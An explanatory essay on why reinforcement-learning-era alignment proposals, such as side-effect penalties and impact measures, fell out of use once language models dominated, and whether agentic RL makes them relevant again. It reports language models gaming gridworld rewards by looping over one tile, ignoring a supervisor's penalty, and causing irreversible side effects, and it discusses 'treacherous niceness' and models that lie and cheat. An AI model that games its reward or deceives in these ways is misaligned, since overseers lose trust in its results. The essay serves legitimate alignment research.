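# Alignment techniques stranded by the shift from reinforcement-learning agents to pretrained language models

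## Reinforcement-learning agents and pretrained language models

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems behave as their builders and users intend. Between about 2000 and 2019, much of the technical work dealt with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers proposed penalties on side effects, learning rules that ignore interruptions, methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and agents that stay uncertain about what they should maximise. The strongest AI systems of the following years were language models, which start by learning to predict text, and most of the early proposals fell out of use.

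Several explanations are possible. Language models may not have the problems that the proposals addressed, or the proposals may have had faults that would have made them fail on any kind of system. The proposals may also become relevant again, because companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, and the resulting systems resemble the agents of 2016 more than chatbots do. The right explanation probably differs from proposal to proposal, and finding it requires a fairly exact understanding of both reinforcement-learning agents and pretrained language models.

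### An agent on a small grid

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the part that makes decisions, interacts with an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

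In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts in the top left cell, its goal is the top right cell, and a vase is in the cell between them. The state is the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. The robot can move left, right, up or down. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 50 and ends the episode (the same values as in *AI Safety Gridworlds*). The straight route takes two steps but breaks the vase, while the route through the bottom row takes four steps and leaves it whole.

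What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward matters, and close to 1, distant rewards matter almost as much as immediate ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves phone users. The drone earns the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but if its battery is low, it earns more over the whole mission by leaving to recharge.

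With γ at 0.9, the straight route has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 49 = 43.1, the 49 being the prize less the cost of the last step. The detour has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 49, or about 33.0. These two figures are the Q-values of "right" and "down" in the starting state. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a stated policy afterwards, here the best one. Q-values for the best policy obey a rule known as the Bellman equation:

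Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The immediate reward is r, and s′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over chance events. On the grid, the best move from the vase cell is worth 49, so the equation gives −1 + 0.9 × 49 for "right" in the starting state, as before.

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes right and breaks the vase. It is working as designed, since the reward contains no term for vases. If the designer adds a penalty of 20 for breaking the vase, the Q-value of "right" falls to 23.1, "down" stays at 33.0, and the robot goes around the vase. Any penalty above about 10.1 would have the same effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses the example of a cleaning robot and a vase, points out that this fix is limited because a real building contains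 a great many things that a robot could damage, and a designer may not be able to list them all.

A program that knows all the transition probabilities can solve the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. Otherwise, it can learn from experience. In Q-learning, the program starts with arbitrary estimates, and after each action it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). It must also occasionally try actions that look bad, or it would never correct mistaken estimates of their value.

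### Why researchers pictured agents like this

A table of Q-values works for six cells and a vase, but for a video game it would be impossibly large. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a neural network to estimate Q-values from the last few frames of the screen. It output one value for each legal joystick action, of which the games had between 4 and 18. The system's moves were all random at first, and the share of random moves fell to a tenth over the first million of ten million training frames. For each game, the network was given only the picture, the score, the set of actions and a signal when the game ended. It beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

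Go followed in 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated elite human players using a mixture of neural networks, self-play and tree search. A successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

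The most impressive AI systems of those years started out knowing almost nothing and learned by trial and error to maximise a score. What they learned was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that had mastered one Atari game could not play another well. It was reasonable to ask what would happen if someone put a much more capable system of this type in charge of a robot or a factory.

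Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons for worrying about accidents: the growing promise of reinforcement learning (RL), the move towards more complex agents and environments, and increasing autonomy. They thought systems that only make recommendations to a person had "relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike systems that directly control something such as an industrial process. They chose RL and supervised learning for concreteness and expected similar issues elsewhere, without claiming that all future AI would consist of RL agents. But they illustrated their five problems (side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions) with a cleaning robot, and much of the work that followed assumed a similar kind of agent.

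*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned problems of this sort into tests. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each gives the agent a reward and has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In one, the agent steers a boat around a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The hidden function measures progress around the track, but the agent can also collect points by moving back and forth over one tile. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent deep RL agents for a million steps on each environment. Both became good at collecting the reward but did badly on the hidden measure wherever the two differed. The team expected this because neither agent had any way to distinguish the reward from the hidden measure. They did not present the grids as realistic, but argued that an algorithm that behaves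 unsafely even in these simple environments is unlikely to do better in a harder one.

### Learning to predict text

A pretrained language model has a different origin. Its raw material is a very large body of writing, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole passage:

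ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ | x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

Training raises the probability that the network assigns to text people wrote. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the actual next token, so the loss is about 1.39 at 25 percent and about 0.69 at 50 percent. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on such text.

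During pretraining, the network's predictions don't change the rest of the passage or which passage comes next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour from a fixed dataset. The robot's first move, by contrast, can break the vase and so change the situation it faces next.

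A model can also be good at predicting text without being useful. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* by having people compete with models at guessing the next token. People consistently lost, even to fairly small models that were of little use for answering questions or writing code.

Yet a good enough predictor can do a great deal. Someone who wants a translation can write the start of a document in which a translation would naturally come next, and let the model continue it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and performed many tasks this way, from instructions and a few examples in the text, with no change to its weights. Used like this, the model is formally a policy, because it maps what it has read to a probability distribution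 over what it writes, but its training used no reward.

### Tuning with human comparisons

Reinforcement learning returned as a second stage of training, after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early paper to apply it to a pretrained model with people as judges. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted the model to produce text with qualities nobody could write a formula for, such as a happy tone when continuing a story. Their method and its descendants are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

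First the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns one number, the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, fits the reward so that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. If one answer's reward is 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 88 percent. Because judging an answer requires understanding it, the reward model is a language model with a new output layer.

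In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score that the algorithm uses has an extra term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the model under training and ρ the original model. The second term penalizes π for drifting from ρ. It grows when π gives an answer much more probability than ρ did, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained only on text like the original model's, so its scores are unreliable for very different text. The penalty also keeps the output varied. In the story task, the judges rated only style, and the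 developers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this score gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the original model gives a curt answer 90 percent of the time and a polite one 10 percent, with rewards 0 and 2. The polite answer's probability rises to only about 12 percent at β = 10, but to 45 percent at β = 1 and 86 percent at β = 0.5. With no penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers to give.

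Training on 5,000 comparisons was enough for judges to prefer the tuned model's story continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles, yet judges preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges were looking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. A learned reward can therefore also miss its target, because of errors by the judges as well as the designers.

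InstructGPT applied the same scheme to general requests on a larger scale. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Judges preferred the largest tuned model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time.

### The six conditions

The early safety proposals drew on features of the gridworld agent that their authors had little reason to question at the time. Six of them matter here:

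1. Designers write the reward and can add terms to it.
2. The system's actions change a lasting environment over many steps.
3. Someone can compute Q-values, or has a model of the environment.
4. The system goes on learning while it acts.
5. The system starts with little knowledge of human norms.
6. The trained system pursues its reward.

Different proposals needed different combinations of these. For example, a penalty on side effects depends mainly on the first three, while a learning rule that ignores interruptions is useful only if the system learns as it acts.

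| Condition | RL agent of 2016–2019 | Pretrained model | Model tuned with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designer-written reward | Yes | No | Partly |
| 2. Lasting environment, many steps | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Q-values or environment model | Yes, in small or simulated worlds | No | Partly |
| 4. Learning while acting | Yes | No | During tuning only |
| 5. Little knowledge of norms | Yes | No | No |
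| 6. Pursuit of reward | Usually assumed | No reward to pursue | Researchers disagree |

A pretrained language model's prediction loss measures agreement with existing text. It resembles a reward only in being a number that training improves. A penalty for broken vases would have nothing to apply to, because no vase breaks during pretraining. The model's probabilities can't replace Q-values either, because they measure how likely a continuation is, and a likely continuation may be a terrible idea.

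RLHF brings back a reward, but designers write only part of it. The main term comes from a reward model trained on human choices, and nobody can inspect that network to determine what it rewards. Designers can add other terms, such as the drift penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also used a cruder one in their 2019 experiments, where they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that had no full stop between its 16th and 24th token. Both terms concern the text itself. A term for effects on the world would need a world in the training process, which the robot had and the language model lacks.

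The InstructGPT paper calls its training setup a "bandit environment" because each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a degenerate MDP with a single step, and contrast it with newer training on tasks of many steps. In the usual implementation, however, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, each token is an action, the drift penalty applies at every token, and the reward model's score arrives with the last one, so a 200-token answer is an episode of 200 steps. Even then, only the answer changes from step to step, and it does not carry over to the next episode. After release, a chatbot's answers can have effects outside the conversation, because people act on them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) distinguished "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf, from language agents, which only communicate, and warned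 that deception and manipulation were more pressing issues for language agents.

Q-values carry over only partly to language models. The algorithm in the InstructGPT work trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate the final score of a half-written answer. This estimate is closely related to a Q-value, but it predicts a reward model's score for the text, not the text's effects on people. A program also cannot compare every possible continuation, as the Atari network did with its 18 or fewer outputs. GPT-2, the model in the 2019 experiments, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens.

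Whether a language model learns while it acts depends on the stage. During tuning, the model writes, receives scores and changes in response. In one variant, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human choices throughout tuning and retrained the reward model 19 times. This produced better summaries, but it was so awkward to run that they recommended collecting data in batches. Once a company releases a model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed until the next round of training. The model can still adapt to what it reads in a conversation, but it loses that adaptation when the conversation ends.

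The fifth condition fails most plainly, and RLHF does nothing to restore it. To the Atari network, a vase would have been a patch of pixels with no bearing on the score. A language model's training text covers vases, people who were upset when one broke, and who ought to pay for it. Presumably, 5,000 choices could train a model to write happily because it already had a usable representation of happy writing, and tuning only had to select it. But a model that has learned a norm won't necessarily follow it. A network that can predict a considerate letter can also predict a cruel one, and pretraining favours whichever fits the preceding text.

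The sixth condition was the least examined. Reward is a number that a training process assigns to behaviour, and the trained system may or may not pursue it. The robot on the grid pursues reward almost by construction, because it looks up its Q-values, which are estimates of future reward, and takes the action with the largest. A large network shaped by reward may contain no such estimate and may act on something else that happened to score well in training. Researchers disagree about which description fits a model tuned with RLHF, and the same doubt applies to many of the deep RL agents that the early proposals were meant for.

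## The argument that the shift left the early proposals without a use

The simplest explanation for the neglect of the early proposals is that researchers made them for a kind of machine that turned out not to matter much. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Researchers designed the early proposals for agents that learn by reinforcement from scratch.
2. The most capable AI systems are instead language models, which get most of their abilities by imitating human writing.
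3. Applied to such a model, each proposal loses its use, because its formula has nothing to attach to, because the problem it solves does not arise, or because a cheaper method does the same job.
4. Later training, and use as an agent, do not change this.

If all four premises are true, the proposals have no use today, even if they would have worked well on the agents of 2016.

The first premise is fairly safe, though it is truer of the formulas than of the problems behind them. Leike and colleagues had to break some of the usual assumptions of RL to state their problems at all. They warned in 2017 that such long-term problems might matter less until someone built powerful general systems, so a few years of disuse while the leading systems were chatbots is about what they would have expected.

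### Three ways to lose a use

The alternatives in the third premise require different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. In the robot and vase example, the formula for penalizing broken vases cannot be applied during pretraining, because no vase can break. Anyone can check this by looking at how the training works. It stops being true as soon as someone trains the model on tasks in which things can break.

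Suppose that a trained language model controls the robot, and its owner asks it to fetch a book from across the room. An engineer could define a penalty over the robot's movements, but would not need one if the model knows that the owner would hate to lose the vase and acts on that knowledge. The engineer can find out whether it does only by observing its behaviour, and the result may not hold for the next model, or for the same model after more training.

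Alternatively, the robot occasionally breaks a vase, and its owner fixes the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions. The added sentence is then a simpler substitute for the early proposals, but whether it is reliable enough depends on the stakes. An instruction that works 99 times in 100 is good enough for vases, but probably not for an agent that can delete a company's records.

### Who has argued it

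Alex Turner devised attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in what an agent is able to achieve. In October 2024, he wrote that AI had developed differently from how he had imagined in 2018–2021, when he expected progress to take longer and to come through real-world robotics and deep RL. The worry about a robot that breaks vases to clean the floor faster now seemed "quaint" to him. A robot run by a language model that understood its owner wanted a clean room would be unlikely to take the request so literally. It might still break vases by accident, because it mispredicted the effects of its movements. (A penalty computed from the same faulty predictions would miss that damage too.) Turner also suggested that people might simply ask an agent to check with them before doing anything drastic.

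These are claims that the problem does not arise in its old form and that an easy substitute exists. Turner did not claim that AUP's formula has nothing to apply to, and he left open a future use for it. He also did not defend the fourth premise. In another 2024 essay, he argued against the idea that pretraining plus light tuning would produce a scheming model, but he explicitly excluded training intended to make an AI agentic and autonomous.

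The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a fuller case in 2023 about language agents, by which they meant programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals, plans and memories as ordinary text. Their main example was a simulated town in which one such agent decided to run in a local election and spent the day canvassing its neighbours.

They argued that a goal written in English avoids the problem of a badly chosen reward. In a 2017 experiment, a robot was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It learned to flip the red block over instead. They thought a language agent told to put the red block on the blue one would not do this, because models like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a block from stacking it.

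Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much language agents would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence, by multiplying four probabilities: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that language agents should reduce the first and third factors tenfold and halve the second, which gives about 0.05 percent. With milder reductions they got 1.9 percent. They chose the sizes of these reductions by their own judgement, so the result is only as reliable as the argument about goals in English.

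That argument has weakened in one respect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that a language agent's model does not change while the agent works, and that nobody tells the model its words are steering an agent. They conceded that if language agents did worse than RL agents, developers would have a reason to invest in RL again. Developers have since combined the two approaches by applying RL to the language models themselves. The user still writes the goal in English, but during training the score comes from a program or another model, and a program can still reward a flipped block as easily as it could in 2017.

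### How much comes from imitation

The second and fourth premises depend on what imitation contributes and what later training does to it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gives the clearest account of why imitation should make a model behave well. During pretraining, if the next letter in a passage is "a", the network becomes more likely to write "a" in that position, so an observation turns directly into a behaviour. By contrast, someone who sees a man waiting in a queue learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. A pretrained model needs no such motive to imitate. It picks up considerate behaviour from considerate writers, along with the habits and desires behind it.

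Byrnes estimates that imitation explains about 99 percent of a current language model's competence. He illustrates this with invented figures, in which the probability of producing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after tuning on human feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result.

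On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, which is closer to 95 percent than 99. But the remaining 2.5 or so make the model much more useful to a mathematician, because it then finds the proof three times in ten instead of once in a thousand attempts. So "most of its abilities" in the second premise could mean either the search that training saves or the results that a user gets. Byrnes says that his rule of thumb may fail as RL grows.

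Byrnes also expects such growth to make treacherous niceness more common relative to lasting niceness. Suppose a pretrained model has three tendencies: niceness that lasts, niceness that turns to betrayal when an opportunity comes, and incoherence or bad temper. Lasting niceness is much more common than the treacherous kind in internet writing. Human feedback removes most of the incoherence, but judges cannot tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checked results would then raise the treacherous share, because it favours whatever succeeds, by any means.

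Byrnes supports this last step with a general argument and with reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. This evidence supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. Some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks that rewarded it, and developers can fix those tasks. Byrnes grants this but doubts that such fixes can eliminate the effect entirely.

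He makes a stronger prediction about what he calls brain-like AI, which nobody has built. It would learn everything by RL, with no imitation. Its reward function would be computer code, and its desires would follow that code regardless of what the programmers had meant. He expects the literal-minded failures that worried researchers in the 2010s to return in such systems as a serious unsolved problem.

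A sceptic can reply that human feedback already supplies a flawed reward, and that a model trained too hard on it just repeats the same word, which is harmless. Byrnes answers that this tuning only selects among behaviours learned in pretraining, and that today's RL algorithms are weak. An algorithm that could build competence from nothing would pursue a flawed reward competently. The dispute therefore depends on how much of a future system's competence will come from its reward, an engineering question that nobody has answered yet.

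*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from about December 2024, makes a similar distinction between ways of training language models. Its author accepts tuning on human feedback, which adds little ability, but objects to "open-ended" RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems and so teaches it to plan ahead. One commenter disagreed, preferring, for any given level of ability, a weaker text generator that has learned by RL to reason in writing, because people can read the reasoning. The author replied that RL rewards only the final result, so the written reasoning may not be the model's real reasoning. Neither doubted that RL makes models more capable.

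The fourth premise is the weakest of the four, because it assumes that a fact about chatbots will hold for whatever developers turn them into. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many respondents thought that the first human-level AI would be a scaled-up language model with added software to make it agentic, while a smaller group thought that larger breakthroughs would be needed first. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, describes RL on top of pretraining as the standard recipe for skills such as mathematics and coding.

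### An equivalence with reinforcement learning

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a position paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, rejects the argument. Tabitha Edith Lee of the Montreal institute Mila and her co-authors argue that AI agents fit the definition of an RL problem because they pursue a long-term objective through actions with delayed consequences and receive observations and feedback on their progress. They conclude that the failures of deployed agents are instances of problems that RL researchers have spent decades formalising, and that the literature on safe RL has principled tools for diagnosing and addressing them.

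The equivalence is real, but it proves less than it seems to. Chess, driving and filling in a tax return are all sequential decision problems, but the early proposals also needed some of the six conditions from the first section. For example, an agent with fixed weights that books a flight has a long-term objective and delayed consequences, but it has no reward to which anyone could add a penalty. The equivalence is more helpful for diagnosis. If an agent cancels the wrong booking on the way to the right one, the older literature provides a name for the failure and simple environments for reproducing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the older remedies work better than the newer ones.

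### Whether the problem still arises

Two studies from 2026 put language models into the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues had built for RL agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models the grid as text and a list of possible actions. They left out the goal and the scoring rule to see what the models would do without hints. In one grid, taking a shortcut loses points if a supervisor is present. If the supervisor is absent, the penalty appears only in the designers' hidden score. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

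In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps as intended. Çağatan and Zhao treat stepping back and forth as an exploit, but the scores don't really support this for the untrained models. All four had a higher hidden score than visible reward in this grid, so they were not gaining reward by sacrificing what the designers wanted.

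Leaving out the goal also makes this a poor test of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim, which was about agents whose goal is stated in English. A further experiment by Çağatan and Zhao tests it more directly. When they told the ordinary version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose substantially, from −9 to 22, but remained far below the 48 that the reasoning version reached with no instructions.

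Their training experiments weaken the argument more. They used RL on the visible reward to train four small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After training, the two larger models earned about 22 points of visible reward in the boat race, but their hidden score was near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. They had learned to move back and forth over one tile. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom, with no such gap between visible reward and hidden score.

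Knowledge from pretraining made the models quicker to exploit the flawed reward, whereas the usual cause of this failure in RL is that an agent has seen too little. The models understood the grid well enough to find the nearest points at once, and training then strengthened that habit before they ever tried a full lap. In the supervisor grid, a prompt that urged the model to explore only delayed the result, and a longer memory of its own moves did not help. The models were small and the worlds artificial, but the experiments tested what matters for the fourth premise, a pretrained model trained by RL on a flawed score.

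The side-effects grid is the closest to the vase example. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved again. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on this grid. The models knew the layout and the rules of movement, and were told to reach the target efficiently. The careful route scores 43 on both the visible and hidden measures, while the direct route scores 45 on the visible measure and 35 on the hidden one. Gemini took the direct route every time, and Claude took it in most attempts.

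Pushing a box into a corner is a classic side effect, and these models caused it despite having read a great deal about care and damage. But a reader can't tell from a grid of letters that a box in a corner is a loss to anyone. The failure shows that a norm doesn't help when the model can't tell that it applies, not that a model would break a vase it recognised.

### Cheaper substitutes

Gallego's remedy required no weight changes or Q-value calculations. After each step, the model received one bit of information, which indicated whether that step was dangerous but not why. After every three attempts, it wrote itself a revised list of rules. Within three rounds, both models took the careful route in the median run, and the rules included a correct warning that entering certain cells from the north was dangerous. Both models also reached zero warnings by the second round in five written scenarios,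 such as a database migration and a compliance review.

The warnings were essential. When the models reflected on the visible reward alone, Claude's hidden score in the boat race fell from 20 to −10, although it had behaved safely there to begin with. The warnings also came from a program with access to the hidden score, which no real workplace has. Gallego argues that a human reviewer can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to state the rule behind it, which seems right. Still, the method relies on whoever issues the warnings to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. False alarms on half of the harmless steps reduced the hidden score by 15 percent on average, and by 59 percent in the supervisor grid. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much, were appealing largely because in theory they would need no such reviewer.

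Companies mostly rely on a different substitute. According to *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026), practitioners took the method that had worked for chatbots, training a model to refuse unsafe requests, and applied it to agents that move money and delete records. They accept that this makes the agents somewhat less capable. Refusal suits requests that are harmful in themselves, but it works badly in the vase example, where the request to fetch a book is harmless and the agent breaks the vase on the way.

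A third candidate is the penalty for drifting from the original model, described in the first section. It keeps a tuned model near human-like behaviour without anyone having to list what the model might break. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that this protection becomes unreliable for an advanced RL agent if the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person.

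This could happen because a predictor that is unsure what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation must spread its probability over many actions. If it gives a harmful action a 1 percent chance, a tuned model that takes that action every time incurs a penalty of β · log 100, or about 4.6β, which a large enough reward outweighs. Cohen and colleagues propose a different principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but so far only as a theoretical alternative. Their result is about advanced agents, and the penalty may work well enough on weaker ones.

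### Other reasons for leaving

The argument from the shift could also be wrong about the history, since researchers may have dropped the proposals for reasons that had little to do with what language models lack.

Some doubts about impact measures predated the shift to language models. In 2019, a year before GPT-3, Turner asked on the forum LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who had just explained a grant for Turner's own research. Habryka thought that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and reported that various other researchers agreed, though he had also spoken to people who were excited about the work.

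The other reason is that researchers began to want different things from a method. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former safety researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a turn to "pragmatic" alignment, meaning work that laboratories could apply to their systems immediately. RLHF began with agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments. Within a few years OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had each built a large language model and tuned it with RLHF, which proved essential to making chatbots that people liked. The essayist regrets these developments and accuses former colleagues of rationalising, so the essay's judgements about motive call for caution, but the companies' published papers make the order of events easier to confirm. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that AI companies, not universities, now do a growing share of safety research. That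 would have left fewer people to work on proposals with no immediate bearing on a product.

The two histories overlap, however. *What just happened?* quotes Anthropic's first paper, in which Anthropic wrote that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". According to the passage, researchers used to have an excuse because they had no highly capable general-purpose AI to study. On this account, the arrival of language models caused the pragmatic turn.

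Like the early proposals, RLHF started on RL agents, but it survived the shift. It needs only a system whose outputs people can compare, so it moved easily to language models. It also made them easier to sell. Its success therefore fits both the explanation about missing conditions and the one about what laboratories could use.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More than one explanation may be true of the same proposal, but they lead to different expectations.

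| Explanation | When interest falls | On an RL agent of the 2016 type | Once training restores the missing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift removed its use | After language models take over | It works | It works, and may be needed |
| It was flawed anyway | When researchers find the flaw, perhaps before 2020 | It fails | It fails again |
| Laboratories preferred methods they could use at once | As research moves into companies | It works | It works, but few people try it |

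Dates alone will rarely show why a proposal was abandoned, since language models and company laboratories grew over the same period. A drop in interest before 2020 would count against the shift as the main cause, but a later drop would fit any of the three explanations. Results on reinforcement-learning agents are more informative, because a proposal that failed on a small grid with a designer's reward and known Q-values would have been useless even without the shift to language models.

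For proposals that did work there, the best evidence would come from a direct comparison. Researchers could train language models by RL on long tasks in which they can do damage that the score ignores. One group would get only the score, a second would also get a sentence asking for care, a third would get a reviewer's warnings, and a fourth would have the early proposal's penalty in its reward. If the first group did no damage, the problem would not arise. If the sentence or the warnings prevented the damage with fewer resources than the penalty, a less demanding substitute would be enough. If nobody could calculate the penalty for such a model, the formula would still be impossible to apply. The two gridworld studies of 2026 cover parts of this design. Çağatan and Zhao trained their models on a flawed score, and Gallego supplied warnings to models with fixed weights, but neither study included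 an impact measure.

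## What agentic reinforcement-learning training restores

In addition to RLHF, developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers call this agentic RL when the tasks take many steps and involve tools. The model acts, changes the state of its environment and receives a reward, much as the robot did on the grid. The argument from the shift assumed that training after pretraining would change the model little, which was easier to believe when that training meant RLHF.

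### Automatic checks

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* explains the new kind of score with two prompts. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost requires judging its clarity and helpfulness, so it needs a reward model. If the prompt asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code that a model writes, a program runs tests with known results and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. Some setups also give partial credit.

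OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use such rewards successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared RL to the cherry on a cake, but Lambert now describes it as a "load-bearing component" of training the leading models.

A check of this kind tests only the result. That hardly matters in arithmetic, where a model can do no harm while working out that the answer is 77. It matters more when the model works on a computer full of files, where its actions can do harm before it reaches the result.

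### One task, several attempts

*Sandman* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure behind production training runs, describes the steps of a software task. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The task contains a description of the bug, the unfixed code, an image of a computer with the necessary software, and a set of tests. The trainer, the program in charge, uses the image to start a sandbox, which is an isolated, disposable computer, usually one of many on the same machine. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads before it writes the next command. The model may search the code, edit a file, run the calendar, see it crash again and try something else.

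When the model stops, the trainer extracts the model's changes to the code as a patch. It applies the patch in a clean sandbox made from the same image, runs the tests there and turns the result into a reward. Then it discards the sandboxes. The whole attempt is one rollout, and the trainer runs several for each task. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

Office work can take the same form. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They describe copies of Airbnb and Excel in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates or build a pivot table. Some graders compare the result with a reference solution, and others are language models that check it against a list of criteria. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in more than 150 simulated domains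 of online services, with rewards that depend on whether the model left the service in the right state.

### From scores to weights

No formula connects the test results to the network's weights, so training works on the probabilities of the model's own actions. The basic rule, REINFORCE, estimates how the average reward J changes with the weights:

∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

R is the reward of a rollout, and b is a baseline, roughly the expected reward on this task. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action aₜ more likely in the situation sₜ. For every action in the rollout, the program moves the weights in that direction if R is above b and in the opposite direction if R is below b. Only the model's own words count as actions. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), for example, leaves the text that tools return out of the calculation.

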